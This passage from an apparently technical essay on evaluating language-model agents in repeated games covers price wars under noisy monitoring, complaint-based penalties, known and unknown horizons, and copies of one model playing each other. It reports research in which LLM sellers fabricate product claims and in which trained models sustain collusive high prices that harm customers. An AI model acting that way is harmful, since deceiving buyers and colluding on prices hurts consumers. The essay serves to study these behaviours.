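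A low score against the optimum also doesn't show whether the agent explored too little or drew the wrong conclusions from what it found. Fish, Shephard and colleagues counted how many different purchase plans each agent tried. OpenAI's o3-mini never tried more than 12 in any 100-period run at the hardest level, although the prompt told it to explore thoroughly. In one run that scored 18 out of 100, it decided after seven attempts that further exploration wasn't worthwhile. The agents did not know how long the task would last or that only their best plan counted, which might have justified some caution. But telling Gemini 1.5 Pro both facts did not consistently make it explore more.

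### Price wars that nobody provoked

Other answer keys assume that players see one another's actions when in fact they see only a noisy signal of them. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed a cartel in this situation. Each firm chooses how much to produce but cannot see what the others produce. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on unobserved random shifts in demand. A low price could mean that a rival overproduced or that demand fell.

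The firms hold back output until the price drops below an agreed trigger price. They then all produce their one-round Cournot equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of rounds before holding back again. If C is a firm's average profit per round while the firms hold back and D its profit during a price war, the total value of its present and future profits is

V = D/(1 − β) + (C − D)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

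Here β is the discount factor, F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a round when the firms hold back, and T is the number of rounds from that low price until the firms hold back again. The first term is what the firm would earn from permanent competition, and the second is what the cartel adds.

Suppose C is 10, D is 8, β is 0.95, and wars last five rounds, so T is 6. Weak demand alone sets off a war after 10 percent of the rounds in which the firms hold back. The cartel then adds 28.0 to each firm's value. A war delays that gain by five rounds, which costs (0.95 − 0.95⁶) × 28.0, or about 6.0. If overproducing earned a firm 12 in one round but raised the chance of a war to 50 percent, the firm would gain 2 now and lose an average of 0.4 × 6.0 = 2.4 later, so it would do better to hold back.

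Since no firm gains by overproducing, none does, and they all know it. When the price falls, they know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't respond to low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. No firm gains by staying out of the price war either, because the Cournot quantities are best responses to one another.

In the example, the firms hold back for ten rounds on average and then fight for five, so they are in a price war a third of the time. If the joint-monopoly profit is 10 and the one-round Nash profit is 8, their collusion index is 0.67. An evaluator whose answer key is based on perfect monitoring would probably interpret the price wars as cheating, or as a cartel that keeps collapsing. Green and Porter disputed the second interpretation, which people had used to argue that regulators need not intervene in such industries.

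Their solution requires a stable industry in which firms compete only in quantities and all watch the same imperfect signal. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the opposite case, in which firms see one another's quantities but not their prices. In the standard pricing test for language models, sellers see each other's prices, so hidden shifts in demand cannot justify a price war.

Perfect monitoring creates a different problem. If everyone would notice and punish a price cut, nobody cuts prices, so the evaluator never sees the punishment. To test for it, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, forced price cuts and compared each altered market with an unaltered copy that used the same random seeds.

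They applied the test to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model they had trained by trial and error against different rivals. After training against a rival that copied its last price, the model kept prices high but ignored price cuts. After training against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match cuts. Either version could reach a profit index of 0.96 when paired with a copy of itself. Only the version that matched cuts could make undercutting unprofitable, and it did so for 10 percent cuts in four of nine training runs.

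Noise can also hide an agent's attempts to punish. Tran and Yu told a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to punish rivals who traded too aggressively in a simulated asset market. It normally responded to a forced deviation, but when it could see only the total flow of orders, which included random trades, it showed no detectable response and the deviation was profitable. Tran and Yu classed its punishments as false alarms. This agent would seem to have disobeyed its instructions if it were judged by a key that assumes visible orders.

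### Penalties based on complaints

Online marketplaces face a similar problem when sellers make false claims about their products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models write the product listings and the platform sees only how often buyers complain. Apart from sampling noise, the complaint rate is

D = p₁H + p₂(1 − H)

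where H is the harm done by false claims, p₁ is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p₂ is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. A completely honest seller still has a complaint rate of p₂.

A penalty proportional to complaints therefore punishes honest sellers, who kept only 91 percent of their sales under the flat penalty the researchers tested. The researchers' own rule ignores complaints up to a threshold and penalizes sellers only for complaints above it. The penalty is harsher for sellers with good reputations because buyers check those sellers' claims less. With p₂ at 5 percent and the threshold at 7.5 percent, honest sellers kept all their sales.

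A calculating seller can lie just enough to stay below the threshold. The researchers put the remaining harm at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.125 if 20 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. They compared their rule with an imaginary platform that knows the truth, removes every false claim and never harms an honest seller. That platform is a ceiling on performance, as in *EconEvals*, and nobody has shown how close to it a platform could get with complaints alone.

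The sellers' behaviour also shows that an agent can see a penalty without responding to it. The models saw their star ratings fall, but this alone barely changed how much they fabricated. When every prompt explained how fabrication would reduce their sales, about half of their added claims were still false. Fabrication fell more when a short note after each fall in reputation told the seller to watch its reputation and sales, without mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in the prompt after the first fall, it cut fabrication by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. An answer key based on the assumption that sellers respond optimally to any penalty they can observe would treat all these prompts as equivalent.

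### When players cannot tell who deviated

Players may see that somebody deviated without knowing who it was. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for companies whose models advise many people at once. Its example is a heist with a planner, a burglar and a driver, played by large populations of clients. Each of three models advises 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent in each of the other two. Under questioning, the planner is supposed to name the burglar, the burglar the driver, and the driver the planner, so that the evidence is inconclusive and all three go free.

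Suppose 1 percent of burglars name the planner instead. All three models advise some burglars, so any of them could be responsible, and the others do not know whom to punish. Shaki and colleagues prove that repeated play can solve this. The models take turns being under review, and the one under review occasionally makes a test move at a secret time. A model that guides 10 percent of burglars can cause at most 10 percent to name the planner. If 11 percent do so, another model must also have deviated, so the model under review is cleared and the review moves to the next one. If the model under review is never cleared and deviations are more frequent than its tests should produce, the others punish it.

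With such strategies, sufficiently patient models can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum it could secure alone. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that clients always follow the advice. It still matters for scoring, because an experimenter's log usually shows which model advised whom. An evaluator who uses the log to fault a model for not punishing the culprit is judging the model on information it never had.

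### Prompts that show more or less than the model allows

Experimenters often shorten the history in a prompt to save space, and this can change the solution. A player that sees no past rounds cannot reward or punish its opponent, so cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is no longer an equilibrium. A player that sees the last round can play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Showing it more rounds does not rule out any equilibrium, because a player whose opponent reacts only to the last round loses nothing by ignoring earlier ones.

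In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that longer histories often reduced cooperation. They ran seven open-weight models in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. Cooperation declined as the history grew in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 percent when it saw 80.

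When the researchers kept the prompt length fixed but replaced the real history with invented rounds of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length was not the only cause. This result needs careful interpretation because an agent given an invented history is responding to an opponent that does not exist. *CoopEval* (2026) found a related pattern in games where agents could see one another's reputations. Reputation systems were more effective when histories were shorter.

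Extra text can change behaviour even when it adds no information in the formal sense. Game theory assumes that a player who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this assumption with second-price auctions, in which bidding one's exact value is a dominant strategy. Three bidders had values from $0 to $49. In one version they submitted sealed bids. In the other, a clock auction, the price rose and no bidder learned when the others dropped out. Both versions used the same rule to determine the winner and the price.

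| Average bid minus value | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The rising price creates a different game, in which players make many small decisions instead of one. The answer key stays the same because a dominant strategy is best whatever the other players know or do. In a first-price auction, the same change of format would have required a new solution.

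The researchers also kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the explanation. Adding a description of what happens when a bid wins or loses cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29, although the evidence weakens after a correction for all twenty prompts they tried. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes, and stronger models had little room to improve. (Rewording can also reveal faults in the benchmark itself, which is a separate problem.)

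A new interface may also change which errors the evaluator can see. In a second experiment, models acting as students either ranked four schools or answered a series of questions about which remaining school they liked best. Claude put 6 percent of school pairs in the wrong order when it submitted full rankings. The question format recorded no ranking errors, partly because a student matched after one answer leaves no ranking to check. When the researchers checked individual answers instead, they found that Claude had got 16 of 194 wrong.

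### Writing the key from the prompts

An evaluator can avoid most of these mismatches by building the formal game from the prompts that the agents actually receive:

1. For each player and each round, write down everything the prompt reveals, including payoffs, past actions, the agent's own notes, and any mention of a final round or of an opponent that is a copy of the same model.
2. Note what each player knows about the other prompts. Two agents can receive identical facts without those facts being common knowledge.
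3. Group together the situations in which a player would see exactly the same text. These are its information sets, and a strategy has to treat all the situations in one set alike.
4. Solve that game. If it is too large, use the full-information optimum as a ceiling and run a good learning program on the same observations to find a score that an agent could have reached.

In the pricing test by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, the prompt left out the demand formula, so no seller could have calculated the one-round Nash price in the first round. That price is still a sensible reference point for judging what customers pay, but a test of competence should compare the agent's profit with that of a learning program that receives the same records and faces the same kind of rival.

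## The assumption about how long the game lasts

A single sentence about the final round can change a game's solution. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection in all ten. Cooperation in every round may also be an equilibrium outcome if they don't know which round will be the last. The horizon of a repeated game is the number of rounds and what the players know about that number. The stage game is the single round that they repeat.

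### A known last round

Suppose two players who want only points play ten rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Backward induction solves this game by starting from the last round. No rounds follow round 10, so both players defect. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so they defect again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

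Backward induction assumes that players keep choosing rationally even after a surprising move. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this and allows empty threats, but it also leads to defection in every round. Suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player might cooperate. A player who defected in that round instead of cooperating would gain at least 1 point. It would lose nothing afterward, because it was going to earn 1 in each later round anyway, and the other player can't push it below 1 as long as it keeps defecting. Since the player would do better by switching, the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

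The result can fail when the one-round game has several equilibria. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $2 and can charge whole-dollar prices up to $10. The one-round game then has equilibria in which both charge $2, $3 or $4. In a ten-round game, they can charge $10 for seven rounds and $4 for the last three, and threaten to charge $2 for the rest of the game if either undercuts. A seller that undercuts at $9 earns $7 per customer instead of $4, but then loses at least $1 per customer in each of the three or more remaining rounds, so undercutting never raises its total profit, even though both sellers know when the game ends.

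### No known last round

Now suppose that another round always follows with probability δ. This is the discount factor, which can also represent how much less a player cares about the next payoff than about the current one. Both players use a grim trigger: they cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and defecting now is worth

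5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator minus the payoff during the punishment. The threat is credible because permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game with δ = 0.5, which lasts two rounds on average, but not in a game that both players know will last exactly 1,000 rounds. Milder punishments require a higher δ to sustain cooperation. If the players return to cooperating after two rounds of mutual defection, a defector gains 2 and loses 2δ + 2δ², so δ has to be at least 0.62.

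### The folk theorem and the answer key

The folk theorem generalises this result. If two players are both patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself is the outcome of some equilibrium. For example, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. Both averages exceed the 1 per round that a player can guarantee itself in this prisoner's dilemma. If each player threatens to defect permanently after any departure from the pattern, this is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.84.

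An evaluator with such a key can mark almost no play as wrong. Always cooperating, always defecting, taking turns, and being exploited half the time can all be equilibrium play. The clearest remaining mistake is to earn an average payoff below 1, for example by continuing to cooperate with someone who always defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

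The evaluator can get a definite answer by fixing the opponent's strategy. Against tit-for-tat in the ten-round game, an agent that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32 points, the highest possible score. Constant cooperation earns 30, and constant defection, the solution by backward induction, earns 14.

The same calculation applies to pricing. In the two-firm logit market, each firm earns 0.3375 per potential buyer at the monopoly price, 0.4117 from the best one-round undercut and 0.2229 at the one-round Nash price. If any price cut sends both firms back to the Nash price forever, monopoly pricing is an equilibrium when

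δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

A firm that resets its price every week and discounts profits at 10 percent a year has a δ of about 0.998. A shared price of 1.70 requires a δ of only about 0.17 to be an equilibrium. Even 2.30, which is well above the monopoly price and bad for both firms and customers, is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.92.

The one-round Nash price is one of many equilibria in a market with no known end. An evaluator therefore can't judge how well a seller played by whether it charged that price or a higher one.

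### How people play repeated games

Since theory allows so many equilibria, economists have used experiments to learn which ones people reach. To make the game's length uncertain, experimenters end it after each round with a probability that the players know. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects who each played several repeated games. The table shows their estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round, for payoffs at which cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least a third.

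| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the odds, while experienced players respond strongly. Comparing experienced human subjects with a language model that plays only one repeated game is therefore uneven. The middle row also shows that people don't always cooperate when an equilibrium would allow it, since only about half start by cooperating even after fourteen games.

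Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about the other player. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how to measure this. Suppose a player must choose between a grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks that the opponent uses a grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. The grim trigger is better when

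q(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) > 1 − q

At δ = 0.5, no value of q is high enough to favor cooperation. q must exceed 1/2 at δ = 0.6, 1/5 at 0.75, and only 1/17 at 0.9. Cooperation is an equilibrium at both 0.6 and 0.9, but it is much safer at 0.9.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this measure to games with a known number of rounds. In a ten-round game with the same payoffs, q again has to exceed only 1/17, so starting with cooperation can be sensible despite backward induction. People cooperate more in longer games, and many researchers had assumed this was because reasoning back through more rounds is harder. Embrey and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the number of rounds but kept the measure constant. First-round cooperation stayed about the same, which suggests that longer games encourage cooperation mainly by making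 it more valuable.

They also explained why earlier experiments disagreed about whether people learn to reason backwards. Across five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, experience raised average cooperation in games of more than eight rounds and lowered it in shorter ones. Inexperienced players switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate as long as the other player does, up to some round, and to defect from then on. This raises cooperation by removing many early defections. At the same time, in games where cooperation has taken hold, the first defection starts to come earlier, because a player who expects others to defect in round 10 does better by defecting in round 9. This shift can be very slow, and some cooperation survived for a long time in simulations based on how the subjects learned.

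### Cooperating until near the end

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps and three co-authors showed that even rational players may cooperate in a game with a known end if they are not quite sure of each other's options, motives or way of playing.

Suppose a player in the ten-round game thinks that the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player could cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move, and defect in round 10. Compared with constant defection, this earns 18 points more against tit-for-tat and 1 point less against a defector, so it scores higher on average when q exceeds 1/19. A selfish opponent who knows this has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because the player will keep cooperating only while the opponent might be playing it. Near the end, few rounds of cooperation are left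 to gain, so selfish players start to defect.

Language models often face this uncertainty. Some models cooperate conditionally and others almost never cooperate, so an agent that doesn't know which model it is playing could reasonably put q well above 1/19. Cooperating may then be its best first move, but a key based on backward induction would mark it as an error.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) proposes a different equilibrium concept, the simple Nash equilibrium, which permits cooperation in finite games without relying on doubt about the opponent. Each player chooses one set of probabilities and uses it at every decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player follows a grim trigger with the same probability in every round and otherwise does the opposite of what the trigger prescribes.

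This rules out defecting only in the last round, because a player who becomes more likely to defect in that round also becomes more likely to defect in every earlier one. Suppose a player departs from the trigger with a small probability in each round. The first departure is about equally likely to come in any of the H rounds, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow it. The player gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so departing brings no net gain on average if (H − 1)/2 is at least 1. With these payoffs, full cooperation is a simple Nash equilibrium in any game of three or more rounds.

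The result depends on which strategies the concept leaves out. If players could also choose to follow the trigger until the last round and then defect, full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Seven's two options don't allow a player to defect in every round, since someone who always does the opposite of the trigger defects once and then cooperates throughout the punishment. Nachbar raised a similar objection in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* to Robert Axelrod's simulation of evolving strategies, where cooperation succeeded because of limits on the strategy set. The concept may suit an agent that applies one rule throughout, but a language model whose prompt includes "round 10 of 10" has the information it needs to treat the last round differently.

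### Twenty-five models in games with a known end

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. The games covered cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, bargaining, risk and depth of reasoning. Every prompt stated the number of rounds and included the full history, and the options had neutral labels that varied at random, as did their order. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, a much narrower spread than that of cooperation rates, which ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The cooperation rates pool ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games.

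In the ten-round cooperation games, the models differed most at the end.

| Cooperation (%) | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
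| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso suggests that three of the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards here. He interprets the Gemini pattern as the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described.

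The opponents matter for both interpretations. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano were in a group of nine frontier models that played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination. Such a program has no beliefs to manipulate. Cooperating with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defecting is the best response to it, whether or not the agent understands the theory of reputation.

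Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. If it used the same rule in round 10, its 57 percent cooperation rate in that round implies that about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. On this reading, the rate reflects its opponents' previous moves, and the model kept reciprocating as if another round were coming. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the last round scores 1 or 2 points less than defecting.

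GPT-5 Nano is the closest of these models to the backward-induction solution, which is to defect in every round, but a player who does this earns only 14 of a possible 32 points against tit-for-tat. An answer key based on that solution would also rank Gemini 3 Pro far below GPT-5 Nano on the nine rounds in which cooperation can raise a player's total score.

Affonso also found large changes in cooperation between model generations. It fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. These models all faced the same kinds of opponents, including one another.

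The comparison between Anthropic's cheaper and more expensive models is less fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, but it played against other language models as well as programs. Its opponents had cooperated in about half of the preceding rounds, while Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 percent. If both models' opponents had cooperated half the time, Haiku would have cooperated about 37 percent of the time and Opus about 49 percent, judging by the two models' measured responses. The gap between them would then shrink from 32 points to 12.

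### Fixed lengths and stated odds

Affonso's models always knew the number of rounds, so his results can't show how they would respond to an uncertain end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) had tested this with people by comparing games of a fixed length with randomly ending games of the same average length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* repeated that experiment with six language models from 2024 and early 2025. The table separates the two Claude models, 3.5 and 3.7, from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and gives a simple average for each group.

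| Cooperation (%) | People | Two Claude models | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 31 | 9 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 31 | 16 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 36 | 18 |
| Another round with probability 0 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| Another round with probability 0.5 | 27 | 83 | 20 |
| Another round with probability 0.75 | 38 | 82 | 14 |

A game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game. People treated the two descriptions alike, but the six models together cooperated 33 percent of the time when the game was described as continuing with probability 0 and 16 percent when it was described as having one round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* attributes this to language about the future, which may prompt models to cooperate even when there is no future. The whole difference came from the two Claude models, as the other four averaged 9 percent under both descriptions.

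With payoffs of 100, 65 and 35 in place of 5, 3 and 1, constant cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. Cooperation should therefore be easier to maintain at 0.75 than at 0.5. People cooperated more at 0.75, but neither group of models did. The samples are small, with 32 choices per model in each one-round condition.

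Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models were similarly insensitive to detail in a public goods game. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy in a single round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared a ten-round game with one that continued after each round with probability 0.8.

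Only the instruction-tuned version of the largest model responded to the type of horizon, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. Expected length doesn't explain the increase, because the uncertain game lasts only five rounds on average. Theory also allows higher contributions when the end is uncertain. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 per round. A player who keeps everything earns 44 once and then 20 per round, so full contribution can be an equilibrium when δ is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5.

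When the prompt added that this was the final round, the same model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings Teo tried. He concludes that it associates an open-ended game with cooperation but does not reason backwards from the end. The second half of that conclusion goes a little too far, because a model doesn't need backward induction to keep its tokens in the final round. It only has to recognise that one round is left and want the most tokens. If it misses the first point or doesn't have that goal, its choice doesn't show whether it could carry out the later steps of backward induction.

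To test backward induction, an evaluator has to find agents that defect in the last round and check whether they also defect in the round before. The opponent must be able to reason ahead too. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54 percent in round 9 to zero in round 10, but this doesn't show that its reasoning stopped after one step, because a tit-for-tat opponent would still have rewarded cooperation in round 9.

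### Games that stop without warning

Many experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds without telling the agents when. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared a hidden end with an announced one. In each period, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each copy were attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. If neither attacked, the program always stopped after ten periods. In one version the models were told that the number of periods was unknown, and in another that there were exactly ten.

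Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. When the end was unknown, 65 percent of the games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. When the end was known, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. Sonnet never attacked when the end was unknown but attacked in all 20 games when it was known.

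Solving the version with the unknown end by backward induction would be a mistake, even for an evaluator who knew that the program stopped after ten periods. The agents couldn't recognise the last period, so the evaluator would be wrong to fault them for not attacking then in the 28 games that stayed peaceful throughout.

Announcing the last period isn't enough to determine the solution, because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them values. Suppose that payoffs add up over the periods and that agents earn nothing after the game ends. With values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that attacks alone in period 9 earns 5, while one that waits earns 3 and then 1 from mutual attack in period 10, for a total of 4. Attacking is better, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1. With values of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but waiting earns 4 + 2 = 6, which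 is more than the 5 from attacking. Peace until the last period is then an equilibrium, and the 60 first-period wars look like a failure to coordinate that lowered the agents' payoffs.

Hiding the last round can also bring back the problem of too many equilibria. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in a finite game. The game's equilibria can then come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, much as in the folk theorem.

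The evaluator also doesn't know what length the agents expect. In a version of Chupilkin's game with three agents and an unknown end, Sonnet described period 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting together, evidently guessing that a game might last a round number of periods. Two of the wars in that version began in period 10.

It is better to state the odds of continuing and let chance end the game, as economists do. The games then differ in length, which makes them awkward to compare. An evaluator can avoid this by guaranteeing a fixed number of rounds and letting chance end the game only after that, a design Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute to Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted. If the first ten rounds are certain and each later round follows with probability 0.9, every agent plays ten comparable rounds and cannot know that any of them will be the last.

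## Copies of the same model as players

In many of the experiments so far, including GAMA-Bench's ten-player games and Chupilkin's attack game, all the players were copies of one model, a setup researchers call self-play. It is cheap, and similar encounters may become common outside the laboratory because many users choose their agents from the same few leading models. But Nash equilibrium is defined by changes that only one player makes at a time. If two copies receive the same prompt, anything that leads one to change its choice will probably lead the other to change too.

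### Shared signals and shared dispositions

In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomise must also do so independently. Robert Aumann relaxed this requirement in 1974 with the correlated equilibrium. A device draws a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its action. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey.

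Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow passage:

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| You go | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |
| You wait | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the robots randomise independently, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/3, and each earns 3.33 on average. Suppose instead that a traffic controller chooses with equal probability between sending the first robot, sending the second and making both wait. If a robot is told to go, the other is waiting, so going earns 5 and waiting would earn 4. If a robot is told to wait, the other is equally likely to be going or waiting, so waiting earns 3 on average and going would earn 2.5. Both robots therefore do better by obeying, and each earns 3.67 on average.

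Two copies of a model have no controller to send them a shared signal. They give each action the same probability because they have the same weights and prompt, but the software draws each reply separately. If each copy goes with probability p, the chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half, whereas a shared signal could make exactly one go every time.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that players will end up in a correlated equilibrium if their rationality is common knowledge and their beliefs differ only because their information does. He allowed "information" to include experience. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so even if training counts as experience, it cannot assign them different roles.

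A signal cannot justify cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma either. A player told to cooperate would always gain by disobeying, because defection is dominant. The case for cooperation between copies therefore needs a different basis.

### Whether copies should cooperate

In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who reason identically must reach the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1. A player who knows this should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

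Evidential decision theory extends the argument to imperfect copies. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the other player makes the same choice with probability c and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns c + 5(1 − c). Cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, about 71 percent. If the other player instead matches with probability c and otherwise defects regardless of the first player's choice, the threshold is 1/3.

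Causal decision theorists reply that one copy's choice does not affect the other's. The choices are correlated because the same weights and prompt produce both. If the other copy's choice is held fixed, defecting earns more, however similar the players are. An evidential reasoner can object that exact copies never reach the outcome worth 5, and that two causal reasoners get 1 each. A causal reasoner can accept both points as reasons to wish the copies had been built to cooperate, but deny that they give either copy a reason to cooperate now.

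Cooperating with a copy is therefore an error that loses 1 or 2 points under a causal or Nash answer key, but it is correct under a superrational key, where defecting loses 2 points.

An evaluator can partly avoid the dispute by scoring the model instead of the individual reply. A developer who trains a model sets one cooperation probability p for all its copies. Two copies that sample their replies independently each earn 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is highest when p is 1. Training changes both copies, so even a causal decision theorist would advise a developer who wants them to earn more to train them to cooperate with each other. The remaining disagreement is about what a single copy should do after training, when its prompt tells it to maximise its own points.

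*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium between these positions. A player that considers changing its strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players must choose the best strategy they could both use. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation yields 3 and a player that switches to defection expects b + 5(1 − b), so cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least 1/2. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models reason, and they doubt they can settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way.

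### What models do when told that they are similar

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma, told them to maximise their own points, and added that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to theirs. Without the similarity statement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had found the same in their CoopEval benchmark. Six of the nine models defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, but it never cooperated at 100 percent similarity.

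In their written reasoning, the models usually justified cooperation by their own payoff and rarely by the total for both players, so altruism is an unlikely explanation. But some of the cooperation was unjustified even by evidential standards. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score when the prompt said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which provide no evidence about the other player's choice.

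Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that planning agents consistently reach stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, those agents inferred similarity from past interactions instead of reading a score. The explanation resembles the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which an agent that models itself as part of its environment can treat its own decision as evidence about similar agents.

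### Thirteen models against their own copies

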